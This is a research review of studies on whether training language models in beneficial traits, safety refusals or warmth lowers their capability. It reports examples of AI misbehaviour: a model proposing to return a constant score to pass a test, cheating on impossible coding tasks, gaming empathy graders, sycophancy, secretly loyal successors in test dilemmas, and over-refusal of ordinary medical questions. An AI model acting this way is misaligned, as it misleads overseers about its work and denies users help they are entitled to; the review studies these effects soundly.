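Jagadeesh and colleagues wrote descriptions of fifteen traits and twelve domains. The domains were health, education, law and ethics, business, engineering, national security, scientific research, mathematics, AI research, games, creative writing, and art and music. For each training example, they gave a language model one trait and one domain and had it invent a realistic conversation in which the trait would be hard to show. Each conversation had its own grading criteria, and the model being trained received more reward the better its reply met them.

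In one conversation, a warehouse has 620 robots, most of them busy moving goods. Important visitors will arrive in 50 minutes, and the director wants the robots' status lights to look brighter, which requires new firmware. The best answer under the criteria is the least risky plan that would work. If the plan includes new firmware, the answer should limit the update to a few charging robots that the visitors will see, set definite conditions for stopping and reversing it, and state the remaining risk. Answering well requires sound engineering judgement but very little concern for other people.

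Jagadeesh and colleagues don't sort the traits into groups, but most of them fit fairly well into five:

| What the traits mainly reward | Traits |
|---|---|
| Concern for people and fair treatment | Human-protective helpfulness; power-asymmetry awareness (protecting the weaker party); universalizable fairness (standards that would still look fair if people swapped places); anti-hierarchy governance (open criteria instead of prestige) |
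| Reading and handling people | Situational attunement (giving help the user can use right now); de-escalatory firmness |
| Honesty | Truthfulness; metacognitive transparency (showing assumptions and uncertainty); constraint-honest pragmatism (not quietly breaking the rules) |
| Caution and openness to correction | Corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown); downside-aware planning; option-preserving patience; bounded initiative (taking reversible steps within one's role) |
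| Doing the job well | Dense usefulness (packing practical value into a short answer); controlled exploration (generating different options, then choosing) |

Of the fifteen traits, human-protective helpfulness, which means solving a task in ways that preserve people's safety and dignity, is probably the closest to care. Jagadeesh and colleagues measured seven of the traits when they tested the trained model on new conversations, but this wasn't one of them. The average score on those seven was 0.406 for the baseline and 0.607 after training, which doesn't show how much human-protective helpfulness, the trait that matters most here, improved.

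### The scores

The model's conduct also improved on tests that other researchers and other teams at OpenAI designed. It did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 evaluations, which covered topics including deception, cheating and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three declines.

Jagadeesh and colleagues report four results on capability and instruction following:

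| Test | Baseline | Trained on traits | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.715 | 0.762 | 4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 0.662 | 0.710 | 4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 0.234 | 0.305 | 7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 | 1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

The gains in science and programming are statistically clear. Compared with the baseline, the model answered about nine more of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and completed 30% more SWE-Bench Pro tasks. The gain in mathematics could be due to chance, because its interval includes zero, and instruction following hardly changed.

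These intervals account for chance variation in a model's test answers, but not in its training. Reinforcement learning depends on which answers the model happens to try, so two runs with identical settings produce somewhat different models. Jagadeesh and colleagues report no repeat runs. If repeat runs had a standard deviation of 2 points, the interval for science would widen to about −1.4 to 10.8, and the one for programming to about 1.1 to 13.1. The programming interval would still exclude zero, but the science interval would include it.

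Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained one model on traits without any health or science conversations, and another on health conversations alone. If both had also beaten the baseline in science and programming, chance would be a much less likely explanation for the main model's higher scores, but they give capability results only for the main model and the baseline.

### What else could have raised them?

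Jagadeesh and colleagues report no capability scores for the control model, which was rewarded for generic helpfulness on the same conversations, so the gains in science and programming might have come from the conversations themselves. Some of them were about mathematics, scientific research and engineering, and the researchers deliberately made them difficult. The conversations also replaced the last 5% of the ordinary training material, which the model may already have largely mastered, and new, harder material could help whatever the reward.

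Less cheating may also explain the improvement, at least in programming. Models trained by reinforcement learning sometimes learn to pass a test without doing the work. In one example, a user needs a better classifier for detecting abusive language, and the only test checks that its score is high. The baseline model suggests changing the code to return a constant high score, while the model trained in beneficial traits suggests training a real classifier.

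SWE-Bench Pro grades a repair by running tests that the model doesn't normally see, so this sort of trick would usually fail. Suppose both models can complete 30.5% of the tasks honestly, but the baseline tries a trick on 23% of those. It would then score about 23.5%, almost exactly its actual score. The two models would be equally skilled, and the better score would come from attempting honest repairs more often.

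It is unclear whether the model cheated less. Jagadeesh and colleagues also used programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. Among attempts where neither model refused, the score for not cheating rose from 0.145 to 0.364. But in a separate analysis of such tasks, the two models misbehaved about equally often (49.7% for the baseline and 47.3% for the other). Reading the models' attempts at SWE-Bench Pro would be a more direct check.

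Honesty and caution might explain the science result, because a model that has learned to state its assumptions and correct itself openly could catch more of its own mistakes. Cheating can't easily explain it, since there is no obvious trick for answering a chemistry question. Catching more mistakes would be a gain in general capability from training in good values, but a completely selfish agent would have just as much reason to check its work.

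Conduct evaluations also overlap with tests of ability. Across 13 OpenAI models, Jagadeesh and colleagues found that scores on 33 conduct evaluations had an average pairwise correlation of 0.107. When they removed the part of each score that they could predict from the models' results in science, mathematics and programming, the average fell to 0.063. So some of the correlation seems to come from competence. Answering a medical question truthfully requires knowing some medicine, and training a model to give truthful answers may reward it for using what it knows.

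### Playing a better character

Researchers found that models trained to write insecure code could start to deceive people and give harmful advice on unrelated subjects, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Jagadeesh and colleagues suspected that good behaviour might spread in the same way. If so, that would explain how training in some traits could improve others, and perhaps capability too.

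They relate this to the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic proposed in February 2026. A language model learns to predict text by many kinds of people, so it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Rewarding a reply makes the model more likely to play the sort of character who would give that reply, and so to show that character's other traits. A model rewarded for admitting uncertainty about a drug may become more like a conscientious professional, who would also refuse to fake a test result.

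Rewarding a model for honesty could raise its scores without adding to its knowledge. Suppose a model can answer science questions as a careful expert, who gets 76% right, or as a careless one, who gets 67% right. If it answers as each half of the time, it scores 71.5%. If rewards for honesty lead it to answer as the careful expert 90% of the time, it scores 75.1%. This shift alone can't raise its score above 76%, which it would reach by always answering as the careful expert.

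If this is what happened, the effect of rewarding concern for others would depend on the training text. It would help in physics if the caring characters in that text also tended to be careful thinkers, but might even lower the score if they were mostly bad at physics. Rewarding any other habit of careful thinkers, such as defining their terms, could help as much.

There is good evidence that training a model to behave well in one subject improves its conduct in others. The model trained on beneficial traits only in health conversations did better than the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health, including tests of deception and of cheating in code. The one trained without health or science conversations gave better health advice. The training also made good conduct more resistant to harmful instructions. On five evaluations in health and mental health, an instruction to play a bad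 medical adviser lowered the baseline's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the beneficial-trait model's from 0.455 to about 0.336.

A simpler explanation is that many of these evaluations reward the same habit of honesty, so training could improve scores without changing the model's whole character. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that they have yet to work out the causes, and that some of their tests may resemble the training more than they appear to.

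### More refusals

The training made the model refuse more often, a drawback that the four capability and instruction-following tests don't show. Across the conduct evaluations, the model refused 23.9% of requests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline. Many of those requests deserved a refusal, but the refusal rate also rose from 0.7% to 8.5% on ordinary medical questions and from 7% to 40% on a test about emotional reliance on the model. In representative everyday chats, it rose from 1.5% to 2.7%.

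Refusals don't explain most of the improvement in conduct. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused, the model trained on traits still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, with an average gain of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model is less useful if it refuses to solve problems it can solve, so a fair account of the alignment tax would include those 12 conversations, except for any in which refusing was right.

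### When safety training lowers reasoning

Most earlier work on the alignment tax studied training models to refuse harmful requests. Refusal has much less to do with care than human-protective helpfulness does, since a model can refuse to explain a poison without any concern for the victim. But this work shows that the training method can easily affect capability, whatever values the developers intend.

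In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of several sizes to be helpful and harmless. The small models became less capable. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before on standard tests when the prompt contained no worked examples, and about the same as before when it contained some. The training may therefore have taught the larger models mainly to recognise a question and answer it, which worked examples also show them how to do. Today's models learn this early in training, so the result is now mostly of historical interest. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes later work by Lin and colleagues in which training on human feedback made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering.

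Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, can lose far more ability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply. In one version of the training data, each reply was a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal. Training on this version cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 0.8%, but its average accuracy in science and mathematics fell from 63.4% to 32.5%. On a test of 30 competition problems, it went from 12 correct answers to 4. When the training data contained longer reasoning, accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but the model still gave harmful answers 30.8% of the time.

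Huang and colleagues concluded that a trade-off between safety and reasoning seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But the model that lost the most reasoning ability was trained to refuse 1,000 harmful requests after a short, fixed thought, with each request repeated five times. Training on equally short answers to harmless questions might have done the same damage, but they didn't include that control.

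The wording of the data matters too. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models lose ability when they imitate text unlike their own. Before training a smaller model on the short refusals, they had it rewrite them in its own words. Its average accuracy then fell from 57.8% to 48.7%, compared with 18.5% when it trained on the originals. Its safety score was a little lower with the rewritten refusals (96.3% instead of 99.5%). Both versions taught the same values, so most of the drop in accuracy with the originals came from their wording.

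*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) points to a related cause. Imitation adjusts the model for every word of a reply, although only a few words may decide whether the reply is safe. Reinforcement learning starts from replies the model wrote itself, which may be one reason Jagadeesh and colleagues found no safety tax.

### Removing the conflict

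Other methods change how the model learns from the data. At each step of training, the computer calculates a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to improve a particular score. In a model with only two parameters, the best step for reasoning might be to raise the first (1, 0), while the best step for safety might be to lower the first and raise the second (−1, 2). Taking the safety step would then make reasoning worse, because it lowers the first parameter.

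Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, remove only the part of the safety step that conflicts with reasoning:

new safety step = s − [min(0, s · r) / |r|²] · r

Here s is the safety step, r is the reasoning step, and s · r is negative when they conflict. In the example, s · r is −1, so the formula changes the safety step to (0, 2), which does not affect reasoning. A safety step of (1, 2) would have helped reasoning, so the formula would have left it unchanged.

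*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, treats the tax as a kind of forgetting. Its method removes everything along the directions important for general ability, so both (−1, 2) and (1, 2) would become (0, 2). This protects general ability from harm, but also discards any help that safety training might have given it. In a model with 7 billion parameters, ordinary safety training lowered the instruction-following score from 64.3% to 51.9%, while this method kept it at 64.0%. But on a broad test of knowledge, ordinary safety training lowered the score from 73.5% to 72.1%, and this method lowered it more, to 70.6%.

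Sun, Liu and colleagues nearly eliminated the loss of general ability from alignment training. The averages below come from different sets of tests, so they can be compared only within each study.

| Study | Parameters | Training | Capability before | Capability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Short refusals | 63.4% | 32.5% |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | Replies with longer reasoning | 63.4% | 56.3% |
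| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | Short refusals | 57.8% | 18.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | The same refusals in the model's own words | 57.8% | 48.7% |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Safety rewards plus reasoning practice | 45.9% | 47.4% |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | 7 billion | Safety rewards plus reasoning practice | 65.5% | 64.8% |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues | 14 billion | Safety rewards plus reasoning practice | 73.4% | 73.8% |

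The small gains at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters don't establish that training in beneficial traits raises general ability. The training also included problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and a matched baseline trained only on those problems might have gained more. In a model with 671 billion parameters, the score on a broad test of knowledge fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* defines the safety tax as a loss that training on safety data "inevitably" causes. The later results fit better with *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey that recommends measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a trade-off.

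### Reading about good machines

Developers can also try to influence a model's values earlier, while it is still learning to predict text. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. About 1% of one model's training text was invented documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems face temptations and behave well. They then gave each model dilemmas with two possible actions. In one, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values.

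On dilemmas that matched the invented documents, a model trained only on ordinary text chose the bad action 45% of the time, and a model also trained on those documents chose it 9% of the time. On dilemmas with no matching documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Much of the difference remained after both models received the same further training in following instructions and behaving safely.

Capability fell slightly. After that further training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven benchmarks, compared with 45% for the model trained on the documents throughout and 47% for two others trained on them only near the end. The losses varied by benchmark. Training on the documents throughout lowered the score on one test of everyday physical reasoning from 66% to 55%, but left instruction following unchanged.

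Tice and colleagues did only one run of each kind because each took about 20,000 hours on a specialised chip, so they can't say how much of the loss is chance. They also point out that the developers of the ordinary text had tuned it to produce high scores on some of these benchmarks, so adding almost anything to it might lower those scores. The model they trained on a similar quantity of documents about badly behaved AI systems would be a good control, but they leave it out of their main comparison of capability.

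These models' conduct changed enormously but their capability didn't rise, which suggests that better character doesn't automatically bring greater ability. However, the models were small, and their training text was mostly about AI systems that decline to deceive people or seize power. A model could learn from such text that an AI assistant is trustworthy without learning that it checks its algebra.

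### Rewarding concern by itself

None of these studies rewarded concern for others separately from honesty, caution and skill. The method of Jagadeesh and colleagues could be adapted to do this. Researchers would start several copies of a model from the same point and give them the same conversations, but grade the replies differently:

- One copy would earn reward only for replies likely to leave the people affected better off.
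- One would earn it for honesty and caution.
- One would earn it for generic helpfulness.
- One would earn it for correctly predicting how the people affected would fare, whether or not its reply helped them.

The copy that makes predictions would show whether any benefit comes from keeping track of people's welfare or from trying to improve it. In simple games, an agent at θ = −45° can serve this purpose, but the equivalent here would be training a language model to hurt people, which could easily cause emergent misalignment.

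The tests should cover only mathematics, science and programming, and the training conversations should leave those subjects out. A fifth copy, trained only on ordinary material, would serve as the matched baseline. The researchers would also have to repeat the training. If repeat runs varied by 2 points, as in the earlier example, they would need about seven runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 3 points.

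The hardest part would be grading concern without also rewarding a warm tone or competence. A patient who asks whether two medicines are safe together is better off with the right answer, so rewarding concern would partly reward knowledge of pharmacology. One solution would be to compare pairs of equally accurate replies and reward the one that takes more account of the patient's situation, for example by noticing that the patient lives alone and might need someone to check on them.

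## Does training language models to be warm make them less accurate?

A warm tone is much easier to train than concern for others, and many developers want one because people use chatbots for advice, therapy and companionship. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested how a warm tone affects a model's answers. They define warmth as the degree to which a model's replies lead users to infer good intentions, so a reply can be warm without helping the user.

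Ibrahim and colleagues started with 1,617 conversations from ShareGPT, a public collection of people's exchanges with ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 replies to sound warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, and told it to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten conversations, from Llama-8b, which has 8 billion parameters, to GPT-4o.

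### More mistakes in conversation

Each model answered questions about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models gave wrong answers 4% to 35% of the time, depending on the test. Error rates for the warm models were 8.6 percentage points higher in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, but the average in the main analysis is 7.4, so the larger figures seem to be for the worst-affected models and conditions.

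In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), someone asks whether coughing can prevent a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm one might say it is "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

Ibrahim and colleagues then added a sentence to each question in which the user expressed a feeling, an attitude towards the model or a mistaken belief. Some of these additions widened the gap between the warm models and the originals:

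| What the user adds to the question | Extra errors by warm models (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with a user's belief whether or not the belief is true. To measure this, Ibrahim and colleagues asked the same question twice, for example "What is the capital of France?" on its own and then with "I think the answer is London" added. A model that answers Paris the first time and London the second can give the right answer but has changed it to match the user's belief. The warm models were about 40% more likely than the originals to affirm a false belief.

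The warm models mostly kept their general ability. Their scores barely changed on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Most of them therefore became less reliable while staying about as capable, and a developer who checked only the standard benchmarks would have missed the harm. This is roughly the reverse of one explanation for the beneficial-trait study's results, that training in honesty led a model to make better use of what it already knew.

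Ibrahim and colleagues don't yet know which features of a task cause the errors. Shorter replies explain little of the effect. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877, but adjusting for length reduced the extra errors only from 7.4 points to 7.0. The errors may arise because people often soften hard truths to spare each other's feelings, so a model that imitates warm language may also learn to avoid disagreement.

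If that is right, instructing a model to be warm should have a similar effect to training it to be warm. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this on three of the original models and found smaller, less consistent losses in accuracy. The largest was 14 points, for Qwen-32b when users stated false beliefs.

### The same conversations without the warmth

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, suspect that the conversations used for training caused much of the loss of accuracy. Fine-tuning changes the same parameters that a model's existing skills depend on. If the new examples are mostly long, casual chats, the model may get better at imitating them but worse at answering short factual questions, because little in the training protects that ability. Researchers call this loss of ability forgetting, and the mismatch between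 the training material and the later tasks is a distribution shift.

To separate the effects of forgetting from those of warmth, Shi and colleagues trained three models of about 8 billion parameters on three versions of 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. One version kept the original replies, another made every reply warm, and the third matched the tone to the topic. The table shows the change in scores in percentage points. "Factual questions" is the average change for trivia, misconceptions and medicine, which both studies tested.

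| Model | Test | Original replies | Warm replies | Tone fitted to topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | −14 | +2 | −9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual questions | −4.3 | −6.0 | −3.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | +1 | −3 | +8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Factual questions | −5.7 | −6.3 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | GSM8K | −27 | −23 | −17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | Factual questions | −9.0 | −5.3 | −8.0 |

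Across the three models, scores on factual questions fell by an average of 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 after training on the warm ones, so most of the drop occurred without any added warmth. The drop was slightly larger with the warm replies in Llama and Qwen, and smaller in DeepSeek.

Llama's 14-point loss in mathematics is the most striking result and one of the hardest to interpret. Before any training, Llama scored 39% on GSM8K when prompted to give direct, concise answers, and 65% when given a longer prompt to be warm. Shi and colleagues think the detailed prompt helped it organise its reasoning. If changing the prompt can add 26 points, the loss after training may partly reflect how the model set out its answers.

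The original replies are also an imperfect control. ChatGPT wrote them, but a second language model rewrote them to produce the warm replies, and it may have improved them in ways unrelated to tone. Xie and colleagues found with refusals that the wording of training data can matter a great deal even when its message stays the same. A second rewrite in a neutral tone would have been a better comparison.

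### What each control rules out

As a control, Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These "cold" models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 percentage points higher and 13 points lower. They made significantly fewer errors than the warm models in 79% of the conditions.

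This shows that fine-tuning on these conversations does not inevitably make those three models less accurate. But a cold style could improve accuracy and so hide some forgetting. Suppose forgetting adds 5 points of error, a cold style removes 5, and a warm style adds 2. The cold model would be as accurate as it was before fine-tuning, and the warm model's error rate would be 7 points higher, although warmth caused only 2 of those points.

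Shi and colleagues' control shows that, at least in small models, a drop after warmth training can't simply be attributed to warmth, but it doesn't show that warmth is harmless in larger models. All of their trained models had about 8 billion parameters, while the cold models had at least 32 billion, and small models may forget more easily. Llama-8b was the only model in the earlier study whose MMLU score fell.

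Shi and colleagues also trained more heavily than Ibrahim and colleagues, with about five times as many passes over each conversation and twice the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. This may be why DeepSeek's mathematics scores fell so much, while mathematics scores in the other study hardly changed.

They also did not test these ShareGPT-trained models on factual questions from sad or mistaken users, where warmth seemed to do the most harm. Their sycophancy test uses opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research. Llama sided with the user 96% of the time before training, so it had little room to get worse. The missing experiment is to train the larger models on neutral rewrites and test them on the questions with sadness and false beliefs added.

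### Fitting the tone to the task

A second experiment by Shi and colleagues provides better evidence that tone matters. They compiled 4,803 examples that were more like the tests and produced two sets of replies to the same questions. One set was warm throughout, while the other was direct about mathematics, logic and law, firm when users were wrong, professional about medicine and safety, and warm only when someone needed emotional support.

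Both versions preserved general ability much better than the ShareGPT training. DeepSeek, for example, stayed at 82% on GSM8K with either. This fits the forgetting explanation, although the examples included questions from the training sets of several of the tests, which would protect those scores in particular.

The two versions differed most on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise states as its belief:

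| Model | Before training | Warm throughout | Tone fitted to task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version) | 68% | 55% | 62% |

Because the questions were the same, the difference between the last two columns probably comes from the tone of the replies. Warmth where it didn't fit seems to have made all three models less honest. But uniform warmth did as well as the fitted tone or better on misconceptions and medical knowledge in all three models, and it raised Llama's score on a programming test from 43% to 50%, while the fitted tone lowered it to 32%.

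Shi and colleagues also added sad, angry, happy or desperate sentences to the tests, which they gave to the original Llama and DeepSeek models and to the versions trained on the 4,803 examples. The added sentences improved honesty on MASK in all six models but worsened medical reasoning in five. The original Llama's medical reasoning score fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis support when they had asked a medical question.

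There was little sign that emotional messages reduced accuracy more after warmth training. On trivia, adding emotion lowered the original Llama's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 5. It lowered the original DeepSeek's score by 4 points and the warm version's by 1. This conflicts with the larger effect that Ibrahim and colleagues found for sadness, but the warm models here were trained on material closer to the tests.

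### Rewarding empathy directly

Fine-tuning on warm replies teaches a model to imitate them. Reinforcement learning can instead reward it for recognising what someone feels and for responding well. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, had a model write a short analysis of a person's situation and then a reply. Another language model graded both, and the reward was

r = 3 / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + 1/r₃) + 0.5 · (b − 1)

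Here r₁ measures how well the analysis identifies the person's feelings and needs, r₂ how well the reply expresses that understanding, and r₃ how supported the person would probably feel. All three run from 0 to 1. The first term is their harmonic mean, which a single low score lowers more than it lowers the ordinary average. Grades of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. The last grade, b, is a bystander's judgment of whether the reply is clear, accurate and free of flattery. Any b below 1 lowers the reward.

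On a test of emotional intelligence, this training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 60.1 to 66.6 out of 100. The score reached only 62.3 without the reward for understanding (r₁) but 66.2 without the reward for expression (r₂), so rewarding the model for identifying feelings mattered much more than rewarding it for expressing empathy. r₁ is closest to what this report calls cognitive empathy. Removing the bystander made the model slightly warmer (13.1 out of 20 instead of 12.7) but worse at handling emotional situations in practice (12.5 instead of 13.4).

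Those tests all concerned emotional or everyday conversation. Shi and colleagues used the PERM code and data to train the same 7-billion-parameter model, with a different grader, and then gave it their wider set of tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy in counselling (out of 5) | 3.59 | 3.92 |
| Programming | 45% | 49% |
| Medical knowledge | 61% | 63% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87% | 87% |
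| Trivia | 35% | 29% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 26% | 20% |

These results come from one model and one training run. The programming test has 164 problems, so a gain of 4 points is about seven more correct answers, and the loss in honesty comes from about eight of 125 prompts. The loss on trivia, about 30 of 500 questions, is less likely to be chance. As with the beneficial-trait study, a copy trained on the same conversations with a different reward would help show whether empathy contributed to the changes.

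A related method rewards the model based on how a simulated person feels at the end of a conversation. In *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a language model played a person with a personality, a problem and a hidden intention. After each reply, the simulated person updated an emotion score from 0 to 100, and the final score divided by 100 was the reward.

The same 7-billion-parameter model improved from 13.3 to 79.2 on a test with simulated people of this kind. Its mathematics score fell from 77.8 to 76.6, its programming score rose from 26.7 to 28.0, and its score for following instructions fell from 70.4 to 68.6. A version that replied without first writing down its thoughts scored lower on empathy (61.7) but higher on programming (33.3) and following instructions (72.3). So empathetic conversation could improve greatly with little change in general ability, but the most empathetic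 version wasn't the most capable.

### How a model can game an empathy reward

The simulated person's emotion score and the PERM grades estimate how a real person would feel, and a model can learn to raise such scores without becoming more empathetic. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Echo-N1*, had this problem repeatedly while training a 32-billion-parameter companion chatbot.

One of the graders gave each reply a single empathy score. It picked the better reply in 98% of test comparisons, but in its training data the better replies had usually been the longer ones. When the chatbot trained against this grader, its replies quickly grew to the maximum length, regardless of quality.

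Another grader judged whether a reply sounded human without seeing the rest of the conversation. It was right 91% of the time, but the chatbot learned to produce natural-sounding sentences that didn't make sense in context. A grader that saw the conversation worked better. For empathy, comparing each reply with a good reference answer delayed the point at which the chatbot started gaming the grader from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. Grading replies as pass or fail instead of giving a continuous score also delayed it. A grader that reasoned in writing about what the particular user needed produced steadier progress.

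The finished chatbot, Echo-N1, followed instructions better than the model it started from (82.6 compared with 79.0), but did worse on a private test of memory, common sense and consistency in conversation (34.5% compared with 45.5%). The score on that test fell to 29.1% when the model learned to imitate conversations, before the empathy reward was introduced. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the mix of training material, most of which was role-play. Reinforcement learning then raised the score by about 5 points, but the percentages fit a test of 55 questions, so this was probably only three more correct answers.

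### Pleasing people and helping them

Warmth training of the kind that Ibrahim and colleagues studied scores a model on how closely its words resemble a warm reply. That isn't a prosocial objective, because the score doesn't depend on anyone's welfare. The emotion reward in *RLVER* comes closer, because it depends on how another party, although a simulated one, feels at the end of a conversation. But people can feel better while becoming worse off.

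Suppose someone with chest pain asks whether coughing will be enough to treat it. A reassuring reply improves their mood by 3 units but delays treatment, which causes 10 units of harm later. Telling them to call an ambulance lowers their mood by 1 unit and causes no later harm. If w is the weight on later harm, the reassuring reply scores 3 − 10w and the honest reply scores −1, so the honest reply is better when w is above 0.4. A reward based only on mood sets w to zero, so the reassuring reply scores higher.

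The warm models made the most extra errors with users who were sad or held false beliefs. A model that cared about users would have more reason to get medical facts right when they were frightened or mistaken, so these results are evidence about the effects of sounding kind but very little evidence about the effects of care. PERM's bystander grade is meant to discourage empty comfort, but in the version Shi and colleagues ran, the grader rated accuracy without a correct answer to check against.

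Making a model colder doesn't solve the problem either. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in conversations where users sometimes deserved correction and sometimes validation. With an ordinary prompt, the models were often sycophantic but rarely cold. A prompt that put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight, but across all 500 conversations it also made seven of the models significantly more likely to withhold warranted validation. About half of these new failures were severe.

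Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists. Another approach would keep the simulated person from *RLVER* but have that person score the advice only after acting on it and experiencing the results. The person with chest pain would then give the reassuring reply a very low score, and the model could raise its reward by learning when chest pain is an emergency.
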